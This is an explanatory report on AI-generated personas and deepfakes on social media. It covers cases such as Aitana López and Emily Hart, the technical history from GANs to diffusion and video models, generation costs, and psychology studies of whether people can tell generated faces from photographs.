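# Realistic AI-generated images of people and fake personas on social platforms

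## What is an AI-generated persona?

An AI-generated persona is an invented character with a human face, a name and a life story. An AI model makes the pictures and videos, and people run the social media accounts. One of the best known is Aitana López, presented as a pink-haired woman in her twenties from Barcelona who trains at the gym, dresses up in cosplay and poses for brands on Instagram. Duran San Juan (2026) reported in *Una influencer factura más de 4.000 euros al mes por fotos* that the account had 404,000 followers in October 2026. Virtual Humans, a directory of computer-made characters, dates her first appearance to 17 July 2023 and names her creators as Rubén Cruz and Diana Núñez, founders of the Barcelona agency The Clueless.

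According to Cruz, clients' projects kept stalling, often because of the human influencer or model, so the agency made its own model, which could not cancel. Llach (2024), in *Meet the Spanish AI model earning up to €10,000 a month*, reported that the staff meet every week to decide what the character will do, which places it will visit and which pictures to post. AI specialists and designers then create the images and finish them in Photoshop, so they can show the character spending a weekend in Madrid without a photo shoot or a change of clothes. One of the designers said the team learned in the first month that "people follow lives, not images".

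The software supplies the woman and her surroundings, and people supply nearly everything else. They gave the character a family, a cat, a zodiac sign and a celebrity crush, according to Blizine's *She has 400,000 Instagram followers and major brand deals. She’s also AI*, a repost of a Fast Company article from May 2026. They also answer comments in the character's name and write to fans who pay to chat. It is unclear how many people do this work. The Fast Company article gives both eleven and ten, and Duran San Juan gives five for the whole studio. Not every picture on the account is synthetic. Fortune (2023) noticed a real breakfast bowl among the posts, included to make the character's life more believable. The character began as a still image, and speech and movement came later, according to Fanvue's *The Creation of Aitana Lopez*, a promotional piece from the subscription site that sells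 the character's adult pictures.

Some viewers thought Aitana was a real person. Cruz told Llach that a Latin American actor with about five million followers had written to ask her out. That story comes from the agency, which benefits from telling it, but the profile at the time did little to show that she was AI-generated. In November 2023 it described her as a "digital creator", a phrase many human influencers also use. The bio later read "AI influencer", and by October 2026 the profile carried Instagram's "AI-generated profile" label.

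### Two questions that sort the accounts

That change of label matters because accounts like this one differ in whether the face belongs to a real person and, separately, in whether the account's operator tells viewers that AI made the pictures. This gives four possible combinations.

Emily Hart had an invented face, like Aitana López, but her account had no label, whereas the López account is now clearly labelled. Hart was presented as a blonde nurse who mixed bikini photos with pro-Trump, anti-immigration posts. A WIRED investigation, summarised in ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart*, traced the account to a 22-year-old medical student in northern India. The student, who goes by "Sam", later discussed the scheme in an interview with KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco.

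The TikTok account deeptomcruise, which began in 2021, is the usual example of a real person's face that viewers know to be synthetic. The visual effects artist Chris Umé put Tom Cruise's face on an actor, Miles Fisher, and viewers can tell from the account's name that the videos are fake. The Instagram account @ayannasoblack used the faces of real celebrities in synthetic pictures with no such warning. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined it along with several similar accounts. One set of images, which drew over 3.2 million likes, showed a young woman in a gym with the actor and wrestler John Cena, who had never posed for it.

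The young woman in those pictures does not exist either, so a single post can show both an invented person and a copied one. It is often more useful to ask the two questions about each picture than about the whole account. Disclosure also comes in degrees. Most of the accounts Indicator examined had no disclosure on Instagram, and their operators appeared to have worded their Fanvue bios to partly hide that the content was synthetic.

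Copying a real person's face without consent can harm that person even if every viewer knows the picture is fake. An invented face belongs to no real person, but hiding that it is invented can mislead the audience.

### The terms

A **persona account** is one whose operator presents it as belonging to a person who does not exist. The term applies whether or not the operator discloses that the person is fictional, so it covers both Aitana López and Emily Hart. An **impersonation account** is one whose operator passes it off as belonging to a particular real person without that person's consent. It need not involve AI, since the operator can copy the person's name and photographs. By these definitions, @ayannasoblack is a persona account rather than an impersonation account because it uses Cena's likeness but is not presented as Cena's account.

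**Deepfake** is a looser word. In everyday use it means a synthetic or altered picture, video or recording that makes a real person appear to do or say something they did not. The European Union's AI Act defines it more widely, as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A persona's pictures may fall under this definition even if its face was not meant to resemble a real person. For example, a picture of Aitana López in front of the Ferris wheel at the Coachella festival shows an existing place and event.

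In a **face swap**, software replaces the face in existing footage with another face and leaves the body, movement and setting unchanged. The Cruise videos are face swaps that use a real person's face. An operator can also put an invented face on a real woman's video, in which case only the persona's face is fictional.

*Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026) defines an AI influencer as a computer-generated persona that posts, gathers followers and endorses brands as a human creator would, though no such person exists. The broader term **virtual influencer** describes the same role but also covers characters that artists drew with 3D graphics before AI could generate them. Journalists no longer distinguish between the two. *These 5 ‘influencers’ are taking over social media* (Kandangwa, 2026), for example, lists Shudu, a character from 2017, alongside much newer ones.

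Most people who use AI on their pictures are editing real photos rather than creating a persona. Someone who brightens a holiday photo or removes a stranger from the background is still showing a real person who was there, and the platforms' rules largely reflect this distinction. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, separates content that AI created from content that AI modified. If its systems find a signal in the file that AI created the content, the post gets a visible "AI info" label. If a photo editor only used AI to change a picture's size or colour, the information appears in the post's menu. The art site DeviantArt, one of the platforms that *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) compares, doesn't require disclosure when the AI part of a self-made image is small and insignificant. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act also exempts certain standard edits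 from its marking duty.

Instagram's profile label, which the company announced on 31 August 2026, draws the same distinction for whole accounts. It applies when the person presented as the face of the profile is synthetic. Creators who merely use AI tools do not need it, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026). Instagram introduced the label because users had complained of finding a profile that seemed human and learning only later that the person in it was AI-generated, a spokesperson said in Engadget's *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account* (2026).

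The hard cases lie in between. Someone can edit their own face and body until friends would not recognise them. The person in the picture is then partly invented, but the account is not a persona account, because its owner is real and is the person who was photographed.

### From stolen photographs to invented lives

Fake personas were on social media long before AI image generators. The old method was to copy a stranger's photos from a public profile and post them under another name. The 2010 documentary *Catfish*, which gave the practice its popular name, follows a man who falls for a young woman on Facebook and finds that a married woman in Michigan runs the profile using someone else's pictures. The operator of such a profile had only the pictures the stranger had posted and could not produce a new one on request. The stranger, or anyone who knew them, might also come across the copy.

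Computer-drawn characters involved no victim, but making them required a studio. The Japanese talent agency Horipro launched a virtual singer, Kyoko Date, in the mid-1990s, and her stiff movement contributed to the project's failure. The first big success on Instagram was Miquela Sousa, or Lil Miquela, a freckled teenager from California whose first post appeared in April 2016. Her makers, Trevor McFedries and Sara DeCou of the Los Angeles start-up Brud, did not explain at first what she was. Some followers suspected that a British model, Emily Bador, was behind the account, which Bador denied. The truth came out in April 2018, after a second character staged a "hack" of the account and Brud turned out to have made both characters. By then Miquela had more than a million followers.

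Shudu followed in April 2017. Cameron-James Wilson, a fashion photographer, modelled her largely on a Barbie doll called Princess of South Africa. Viewers who saw her wearing real cosmetics disagreed about whether they were looking at a photograph, and critics objected that a white man was profiting from the image of a Black woman. Skilled people had to spend time making each new picture of Miquela or Shudu, which kept the number of such characters small.

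Around 2019, invented faces became nearly free to make. By then, generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real photographs, could produce convincing portraits. A website called This Person Does Not Exist showed a new one each time a visitor reloaded the page. Operators of fake accounts soon began using such portraits, and in December 2019 Facebook removed a large political network in which some profiles had them. The portraits were single head-and-shoulders pictures. Operators could generate as many faces as they wanted but had no easy way to show the same person again, at the beach or with a friend, so the faces served mostly as profile photos.

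A persona needs identity consistency, meaning a face and body that stay recognisable across many pictures. As newer generators made this practical, creators moved from single portraits to depicting whole lives. The persona Aitana López, which appeared in 2023, had a team and an agency behind it, while one student working from home was behind Emily Hart. Production has also become faster. Núñez told Fast Company that López's agency can make a month of content in a morning.

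For anyone trying to unmask a fake account, the shift from stolen to invented pictures took away the most dependable method. A stolen photograph has an original somewhere. A reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture across the web, may find it, and the owner can then confirm the theft and demand that the platform act. A picture from a generator has no original, no photographer and no owner who might complain. A search finds nothing, or finds only the persona's own posts. And finding nothing proves little, because most genuine private snapshots have no match online either. (Impersonation is the exception, since the copied person does exist and can object.)

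### How to measure a test for generated pictures

Because there is no original to look for, people first look for evidence in the picture itself. Researchers have tested human viewers and detectors, which are programs that estimate whether a picture is generated. Their results often use the same four measures, which a small example can explain.

Take 100 pictures of people, of which 20 come from a generator and 80 are photographs. A detector goes through them all:

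| | Called generated | Called real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Real photographs | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The **base rate** is the share of pictures in the pile that are generated, here 20%. It does not depend on how good the detector is. The **detection rate** is the share of generated pictures that the detector catches, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The **false positive rate** is the share of real photographs that it wrongly calls generated, here 8 of 80, or 10%.

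Neither of the last two numbers is very useful without the other. A detector that called every picture generated would have a perfect detection rate, but it would also mislabel every picture of a real person. Even with respectable numbers, this detector was wrong about 8 of the 26 pictures it called generated, and that proportion gets worse as generated pictures become rarer.

Most detectors give each picture a score rather than a yes or no, and someone chooses the score above which a picture counts as generated. With a stricter cut-off, the same detector might catch only 14 of the 20 generated pictures (70%) and wrongly flag 2 of the 80 photographs (2.5%). Comparing two detectors at different cut-offs is therefore misleading, so researchers often report a number that does not depend on the cut-off.

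That number is the **AUROC**, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen generated picture a higher score than a randomly chosen real photograph. The example contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, and if the generated picture scores higher in 1,520 of them, the AUROC is 95%. A detector that guessed would get 50%, and one that scored every generated picture above every real one would get 100%. A high AUROC means that a good cut-off may exist, but the cut-off the detector's makers chose can still label many photographs of real people as generated.

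## How did realistic images and videos of people become cheap to make?

A detector's scores apply only to the generators it was tested on, and generators have changed every few years. The first GANs, in 2014, made thumbnail-sized faces. By late 2026, anyone could spend about a dollar to order a fifteen-second video of an invented woman talking to the camera. Several separate advances in between each removed a limit on what an operator could do with an invented person.

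### Two competing networks

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the University of Montreal published the GAN in 2014. One of its two networks, the generator G, turns a list of random numbers z into a picture. The other, the discriminator D, takes in a picture and puts out the probability that it is a real photograph. Training pushes the two networks in opposite directions on a single score:

score = average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

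Here x stands for real photographs. The discriminator raises the score by giving real photographs high probabilities and generated pictures low ones. The generator affects only the second term and lowers the score by making pictures the discriminator rates as probably real.

If the discriminator gives real photographs 0.9 and generated pictures 0.1, the score is log 0.9 + log (1 − 0.1), or about −0.21. If the generator improves until the discriminator can do no better than 0.5 on every picture, the score falls to log 0.5 + log (1 − 0.5), or about −1.39. In theory, training ends there, with generated pictures that vary just as real ones do. In practice, training often broke down earlier because one network overpowered the other, or because the generator found a few faces that fooled the discriminator and kept producing those.

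Tero Karras, Samuli Laine and Timo Aila of the chip company Nvidia solved enough of these problems to make convincing portraits at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Their model StyleGAN, published in December 2018, converts the random numbers into "styles" and feeds these into the generator layer by layer. Styles in the early layers control the pose and shape of the face, and styles in the later layers control colouring and fine detail. They trained it on 70,000 portraits from the photo site Flickr. In February 2019 a software engineer, Phillip Wang, used the model for the website This Person Does Not Exist, which showed a new face at each reload.

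The formula above doesn't take a description as input, which was the GAN's main weakness for anyone who wanted a persona. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* that a GAN produces faces in the style of its training pictures, and that users typically could not choose the person's gender or ethnicity, or the background. Making several pictures of the same person was just as awkward, because the same random numbers give exactly the same picture. Researchers learned to adjust the numbers so that a face smiled, aged or turned a little, but the result was still a tightly cropped portrait, because StyleGAN's training set contained nothing else.

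### Pictures from a description

In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, showed that a method without any contest could make pictures about as good as a GAN's. A diffusion model learns from photographs that software has deliberately spoiled with random noise. After t steps of spoiling, the picture is

x_t = √a_t × x_0 + √(1 − a_t) × ε

where x_0 is the original photograph, ε is the noise, and a_t falls from almost 1 (nearly all photograph) to almost 0 (nearly all noise). The network receives the spoiled picture and the step number and has to estimate the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate, ε_θ:

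loss = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, a_t at that step is 0.25, and the noise is 0.5, the noisy pixel is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × 0.5 = 0.833. If the network estimates the noise as 0.4, the loss for this pixel is only 0.1² = 0.01, but removing all the estimated noise at once would give a brightness of about 0.97 instead of 0.8. The software therefore removes only part of the noise, has the network estimate again from the slightly cleaner picture, and repeats this dozens of times. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and does the same.

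Because the network only has to estimate noise, training is much steadier than a GAN's, and it is easy to add a description. The developers train on pictures with captions and give the network the caption as a further input. For some of the training pictures they leave the caption out, so that one network learns to estimate the noise with a description and without one. When someone asks for a picture, the software computes both estimates and exaggerates the difference between them:

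guided estimate = estimate without caption + w × (estimate with caption − estimate without caption)

If the two estimates for a pixel are 0.2 and 0.3 and w is 3, the guided estimate is 0.5. A larger w makes the picture match the caption more closely but reduces variety. With captions, an operator could put an invented woman on a beach or in a hospital corridor, which StyleGAN's users could not do.

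Early diffusion models took more computation per picture than GANs, because they needed dozens of passes through the network, each covering every pixel, where a GAN needs one. Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and colleagues removed most of that computation in a 2022 paper. They trained one network to compress a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers and another to turn the grid back into a picture, then ran the noising and denoising on the small grid. A colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels has three values per pixel, or 786,432 numbers. The compressed version has 64 × 64 positions with four values each, or 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer.

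The reduction in computation can be more than 48-fold. Generators use a technique called attention, which compares positions in the picture with one another, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of positions. The full picture has 262,144 positions and the small grid has 4,096, which means 64 times fewer positions and 4,096 times fewer pairs to compare. The real gain was smaller because earlier diffusion models used attention only on shrunken copies of the picture. The model expands the grid back to full size only once, at the end. Compressing the picture loses some detail, which is one reason early models of this kind distorted small faces in the background.

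The resulting model, Stable Diffusion, came out in August 2022 with open weights, so anyone could download it and run it on a home computer with a good graphics card, outside the developer's control.

### The same person twice

Thousands of faces can fit the same caption, so someone who asked Stable Diffusion twice for a freckled woman with pink hair got two different women. Researchers have developed three ways to generate the same person repeatedly, each of which takes less computing than the one before.

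DreamBooth, which Nataniel Ruiz and colleagues at Google and Boston University published in August 2022, further trains a finished image model on three to five photographs of one subject. The photographs are captioned with a rare word that has little meaning for the model, and training links that word to the subject. With so few pictures, the model can start to give every woman the subject's face. To prevent this, Ruiz and colleagues added a second part to the loss, which trains the model to keep reproducing ordinary pictures of the same category that it made before the extra training. The method works the same way for real and invented faces.

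DreamBooth changes the whole model, so each subject needs a full copy. The main network of the first Stable Diffusion has about 860 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which take up about 1.7 gigabytes at two bytes each. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft had developed in 2021 for language models, avoids the copying. It leaves the original weights W alone and learns a small correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

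new weights = W + B × A

A layer with 1,280 inputs and 1,280 outputs has 1,280 × 1,280 = 1,638,400 weights. If A has 8 rows and 1,280 columns, and B has 1,280 rows and 8 columns, each contains 10,240 numbers. The correction then has 20,480 numbers, 1/80 as many as the layer. If the same ratio held for every layer, the 1.7 gigabytes would shrink to about 20 megabytes, roughly the size of a few phone photos. The correction cannot represent every possible change to the layer, but learning one face does not seem to need many different changes. One downloaded model can therefore be used for any number of invented people, with a small file for each.

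Newer generators need no extra training. They accept reference photographs along with the caption, convert the photographs into numbers, and use those numbers to build the picture. Google's Nano Banana 2 keeps up to five characters and 14 objects consistent across several pictures and takes four to six seconds per picture, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*. It builds on one of Google's language models, but Google has not disclosed how the part that draws the picture works, so it may not be a diffusion model of the kind described above.

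An experiment by Kramer and colleagues shows how much control ChatGPT gives users over the images it makes. The researchers uploaded 96 real portraits one at a time and asked for a new, fictional person with the same general characteristics, lighting and background. ChatGPT produced a matching image for each, and viewers took most of these for photographs. A StyleGAN user could not have made such a set. ChatGPT would not depict children, so the researchers asked for an adult when the original showed a child.

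### From a picture to a clip

Five seconds of video at 24 frames per second is 120 frames. At 1,280 × 720 pixels, those frames contain about 332 million numbers, about 420 times as many as the 512-pixel picture. Video models therefore compress time as well as width and height. A model that shrinks width and height eightfold each and time fourfold has 256 times fewer positions to process, though each position holds more values.

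The network also has to process the frames together, because a face generated separately in each frame would flicker and change. By comparing positions across time, it can keep the face consistent even when the person turns away and back. OpenAI's first Sora model, from February 2024, was an early success at this. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the company described it as the first time video generation "started to seem like it was working" and said objects continued to exist when out of sight.

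A video model that works only from text also generates a different face for each clip. Starting from an image solves most of this problem, because the user supplies the first frame and the model only has to continue it. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, used both methods to build a collection of 2,420 synthetic clips of people speaking in public. For the text version, they had a language model describe a real video and gave the description to the generators. For the image version, they gave the generators the video's first frame.

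A video model that starts from a single image has to invent whatever the image doesn't show, such as the back of a person's head. Extra reference photographs help with this. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips per job, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Google released its video model Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash on 5 November 2026 and demonstrated it with far fewer references. From one photograph of a fashion model and product pictures of three outfits, Gemini made a 15-second shot in which she turns all the way round, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *谷歌发布Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash视频模型* (2026). Company demonstrations show the best results, so typical ones may be worse.

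Talking avatars were at first made with separate software, which took a portrait and a recording of speech and moved the lips and head to match. The rest of the picture hardly moved. General video models now do much of this job because they generate sound and picture together. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash matches lips to speech more accurately than the previous version and can tell several speakers apart. Google has been more careful with voices than with faces. When it introduced the Omni family, it let users build avatars with their own voice but held back features for altering speech while it tested them, eWeek reported in *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*.

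Clips are still short, though longer than a year ago. The first Gemini Omni model stopped at 10 seconds, but Google told eWeek that it had chosen this limit and that the technology did not require it. The November version makes 15-second clips, and Seedance 2.5 makes 30-second clips and can extend them. Its predecessor, Seedance 2.0, could already produce several shots in one pass, and *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* notes that this helps keep a character the same from shot to shot. Corrections have also become easier, because users of the new Google model can ask it to change the background or lighting of a finished clip without generating the whole clip again.

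### The leading generators in late 2026

Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous results, ranks 51 models that turn images into video. On 1 December 2026, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash was first with 1,510 points, followed by Kling 4.0 with 1,498, and MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.5 with 1,495 each (Arena, 2026). These differences are tiny, since a 15-point lead on this kind of scale means that voters prefer the leader in about 52 of 100 comparisons. Six of the top eight models come from Chinese companies.

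MiniMax H3 is an open-weight model, so anyone who downloads it gets almost the best quality available, and no company can refuse their requests. The other open-weight models are mostly well behind. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, a text-to-video ranking from late November, H3 had 1,159 points and Pika H3 Flex, whose name suggests that it builds on H3, had 1,124. The next model, LTX-2.5 Fast, had 939, so H3 would win nearly four out of five comparisons against it.

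Open and closed models differ less in quality than in which requests they refuse. Shykula and colleagues used open models on their own machines to make clips of official statements, studio interviews, and people talking informally to the camera. They also used four commercial models through a paid platform. They didn't request official statements from those models, to avoid breaking the platform's terms, and the providers rejected six of their other requests.

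Prices vary widely and have little to do with quality. The table gives the makers' list prices in autumn 2026. The Google price comes from 凤凰网, the FLUX price from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, and the rest from the November ranking.

| Video model | Open-weight | Price per minute of video |
|---|---|---|
| Pika H3 Flex | yes | $2.10 |
| FLUX 3 Max (720p) | no | $2.55 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (720p) | no | $4.20 |
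| MiniMax H3 (768p) | yes | $4.80 |
| LTX-2.5 Pro | yes | $10.20 |

The prices of the open-weight models are what their makers charge to run them for a customer. Users who run the models themselves pay for computing instead.

A few months earlier, in August, prices varied much more, from $0.30 to $24 a minute on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. The most expensive model, Google's Veo 3.1, ranked tenth, while the top three cost between $6 and $9.07. In June, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* ranked OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, at $30 a minute, slightly below the ordinary Sora 2, at $6. Competition has brought prices down. According to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, Grok Imagine 1.0 topped a quality ranking at a fraction of its competitors' prices. Google Cloud advertised the earlier Gemini Omni Flash at $0.10 a second ($6 a minute),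 and Google charges $0.07 ($4.20 a minute) for the new one.

The information on still pictures is older. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT Image 2 led Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* by a wide margin, with 1,339 points against 1,265 for both GPT Image 1.5 and HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, and 1,255 for Nano Banana 2. Newer models have since come out, including Nano Banana 2.1, which LM Market Cap's *Text-to-Image Leaderboard* dates to 6 October. An anonymous comparison page, simplemetrics' *Which image model costs less per image*, lists prices per picture of $0.053 for GPT Image 2, $0.067 for Nano Banana 2 and $0.134 for Nano Banana Pro. Even if these prices are off by half, a still picture costs cents.

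### What became of Sora's cameos

OpenAI's Sora app, which opened in September 2025, was the best-known attempt to put a real person's likeness under that person's control. Users scanned their faces and could then make videos of themselves or let other people do so. OpenAI called these likenesses "cameos" and renamed them "characters" after it lost in court to a company named Cameo, iAfrica reported. Downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November 2025. The system did not protect people who had not scanned their faces, including the dead. After users made what OpenAI called "disrespectful depictions" of Martin Luther King Jr., the company temporarily blocked videos of him, CBS News reported in *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*.

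OpenAI closed the app and website on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end date for access by outside software, according to its notice *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The company told CBS News that demand for computing was growing and that the Sora team would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* described the closure as part of cuts to side projects that used a lot of servers. The cameos are not given as a reason in any of these explanations.

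In October The Information reported that OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a start-up whose founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, the former head of Sora research. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026) describes the planned product as a professional tool for film-makers. The two sides had not settled the terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would receive the model's weights.

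Although the app is gone, people can still put a real person into a generated video, because the leading video models now accept reference images. A reference photograph is a weaker basis for consent than a face scan. The person who makes a cameo has to be present and can decide who uses it, whereas anyone can upload a photograph of someone else. A company can block such uploads on its own service, but not when the model runs on the user's own computer.

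### What one persona costs per month

Suppose an account posts one picture and one 15-second clip every day for 30 days. Not every result is usable, so suppose also that the operator generates five pictures and three clips for each one posted. At the list prices for GPT Image 2 and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, the bill looks like this:

| | Posted | Generated | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 30 | 150 | $0.053 each | $7.95 |
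| Video | 7.5 minutes | 22.5 minutes | $4.20 per minute | $94.50 |
| Total | | | | $102.45 |

The total depends heavily on the number of discarded attempts, which is a guess. An operator who kept every result would pay about $33. With the same number of discarded attempts as in the table, the total would be about $55 using Pika H3 Flex for the video and about $548 using Veo 3.1 at its August price. An account that posts only pictures costs less than $10 a month.

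The only estimate from inside the industry came in April 2026, when Zuhair Lakhani told The New York Times that the AI-generated Trump supporters then spreading on TikTok cost $1 to $3 per post to make. The Star reprinted the article as *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*. Lakhani co-founded Doublespeed, a company that sells synthetic influencers, so he knows the costs but also has a reason to make them sound low. His estimate is still consistent with the list prices. One 15-second clip from Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash costs $1.05, and three attempts cost $3.15.

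Running an open-weight model yourself isn't always cheaper than using a paid service. On one Nvidia H200, a high-end data-centre chip, Shykula and colleagues needed about 33 minutes to make a five-second clip with Wan 2.2, 12 minutes with HunyuanVideo 1.5 and 3 minutes with a distilled version of LTX 2.3. Developers train a distilled model to reach in a few denoising steps a result that normally takes many. All 1,626 clips from these models took around 440 hours of chip time, an average of 16 minutes each. Rental prices vary, but assuming $3 an hour for the chip, a clip costs $1.65 with the slowest model and $0.15 with the fastest. Google charges $0.35 for a clip of the same length.

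Occasional users may pay nothing. Google made the first Gemini Omni model free in YouTube Shorts and its YouTube Create app, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* that free users can try some of the new model's features in two other Google products.

These sums don't include wages for the people who plan the posts and answer the fans. Doublespeed advertises that one person can now do what used to take a 30-person team and $40,000, at 10% of the cost. That is a sales claim, but even the implied $4,000 is far more than the video in the table costs. Aitana López's agency claims to make a month of content in a morning. Even at that pace, two people paid €20 an hour would earn €160 for four hours' work, which is more than the generators charge.

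## Can people tell a generated face from a photograph?

Psychologists generally test whether people can tell generated faces from photographs of real people by showing volunteers a mix of both, usually half and half, and asking which is which. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, average scores ranged from 42%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, to 85%. Much of that spread seems to come from how the researchers chose and prepared the pictures.

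### Faces that looked more real than real ones

Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid published the best-known early test in 2022. They generated the faces with StyleGAN2, a successor to the generator behind This Person Does Not Exist. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) reports that 315 people each judged 128 faces and got 48.2% right, no better than chance. They did worst on White faces, perhaps because the generator had learned mostly from photographs of White people. In a second experiment, 219 people who had first learned which flaws to look for got 59% right, according to *What you see is not what you get anymore*. A third group rated the generated faces 7.7% more trustworthy than the real ones.

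A year later Elizabeth Miller and colleagues reported that viewers judged generated White faces to be human more often than photographs of real people. Miller's team called this "AI hyperrealism".

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, use a common model of face perception to explain why people mistake GAN-generated faces for real ones. Each face is a point in a space whose dimensions are features, such as the length of the nose or the distance between the eyes. The average face sits in the middle, and faces further out look more distinctive. Real faces cluster near the middle because most people are close to average on any one feature. A GAN trained on those faces produces faces that cluster there even more tightly. These faces look average and familiar, and viewers misread that familiarity as a sign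 of a real person.

Viewers who saw no difference between generated faces and photographs would get about half the answers right, so viewers who reliably score well below 50% must be noticing a difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

### Super-recognisers and a five-minute lesson

Gray and colleagues ran the test again with StyleGAN3, a newer version, and 664 people. Of these, 283 were super-recognisers, who score far above average at remembering and matching faces. The team gave 290 volunteers a five-minute lesson, in which they saw examples of flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, then judged ten faces and learned the answers. Some volunteers judged one face at a time, while others saw a photograph and a generated face side by side and had to pick the generated one.

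| | No lesson | Five-minute lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Single faces: generated faces that ordinary viewers caught | 31% | 51% |
| Single faces: generated faces that super-recognisers caught | 41% | 64% |
| Pairs: correct choices by ordinary viewers | 42% | 48% |
| Pairs: correct choices by super-recognisers | 54% | 64% |

With single faces, the lesson appears to help ordinary viewers a great deal. But a detection rate also rises when people simply call more faces generated, so psychologists use a measure called d′ ("d-prime") that takes both kinds of answer into account:

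d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false positive rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5, and 31% becomes about −0.5. A viewer who catches 69% of the generated faces and wrongly flags 31% of the photographs has a d′ of about 1. A viewer who flags generated faces and photographs at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is.

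Ordinary viewers without the lesson had a d′ of −0.49. Combined with their detection rate of 31%, this implies that they judged somewhere between 40% and 50% of the real photographs to be generated. After the lesson their d′ was −0.07, which is not reliably different from zero, and they labelled roughly half of all the faces as generated. They no longer showed hyperrealism, but they were guessing. Super-recognisers had a d′ of 0.02 without the lesson and 0.74 after it, so they did learn to tell the faces apart, though they still missed more than a third of the generated ones.

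Dunn, White and colleagues, in *Too good to be true*, also found that super-recognisers had only a modest advantage. After the researchers removed faces with obvious flaws, 36 super-recognisers beat a typical sample by 15% and a group of 89 motivated volunteers by 7%. People with average ability scored slightly above chance but were still confident in their answers, Gilbert (2026) reported for the University of New South Wales in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*. In that article the researchers speak of the most advanced face generators, but according to Gray and colleagues the faces came from StyleGAN2, which dates from about 2020.

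### Faces the viewer already knows

A generated picture of a celebrity such as Paul Rudd has to match a face that many viewers know well, unlike a picture of an invented person. Kramer and colleagues tested whether knowing the face helps people tell generated pictures from photographs. They collected photographs of 100 celebrities, had ChatGPT make a new picture from each, and showed 115 people either the photograph or the generated version. ChatGPT refused to depict some celebrities, including Tom Hanks, so the researchers replaced them with others.

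Viewers got 52% right, which is no better than chance. They were better at accepting real photographs of faces they knew well (an estimated 79%, against 59% for faces they hardly knew). Familiarity didn't help them spot generated pictures, and they caught about 29% when they knew the face and 34% when they didn't. Viewers seem to tolerate a lot of variation in how a familiar person looks, so they still accept a slightly wrong likeness.

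Comparing a picture with real photographs helped viewers more than relying on memory did. When the team placed two photographs of the same celebrity beside the picture and labelled them as real, the estimated share of generated pictures that viewers identified rose from 32% to 56%. When the photographs were unlabelled and viewers had to say which of the three pictures, if any, was generated, they identified the generated one in a third of the cases where there was one.

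Comparing an account's pictures with known photographs is useful against impersonation, because anyone can look up photographs of the real person from a source they trust. An invented persona has no such photographs, since its other pictures come from the same operator.

### An experiment with 85% correct

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, got a very different result from a large online game. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 each judged ten real photographs, five portraits generated by ChatGPT and five by Google's Imagen 3. They averaged 85.2%, and half scored 90% or more.

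Accuracy fell with age, by 0.61 percentage points per year among phone users and 0.23 among computer users. At those rates, a 65-year-old would score about 24 points below a 25-year-old on a phone and about 9 points below on a computer. On phones, women in their sixties scored 16 points below men of the same age. No such gap appeared on computers, but few older people used them, so the test could easily have missed one.

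Accuracy also varied by generator, with phone users catching 88% of the Imagen portraits and 80% of the ChatGPT portraits. Those who rated themselves better at spotting generated pictures tended to score higher. Self-assessment may predict accuracy better when the pictures contain clues that people can use, which could be why it predicted accuracy so poorly in the experiment by Dunn and colleagues.

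### Why the scores run from 42% to 85%

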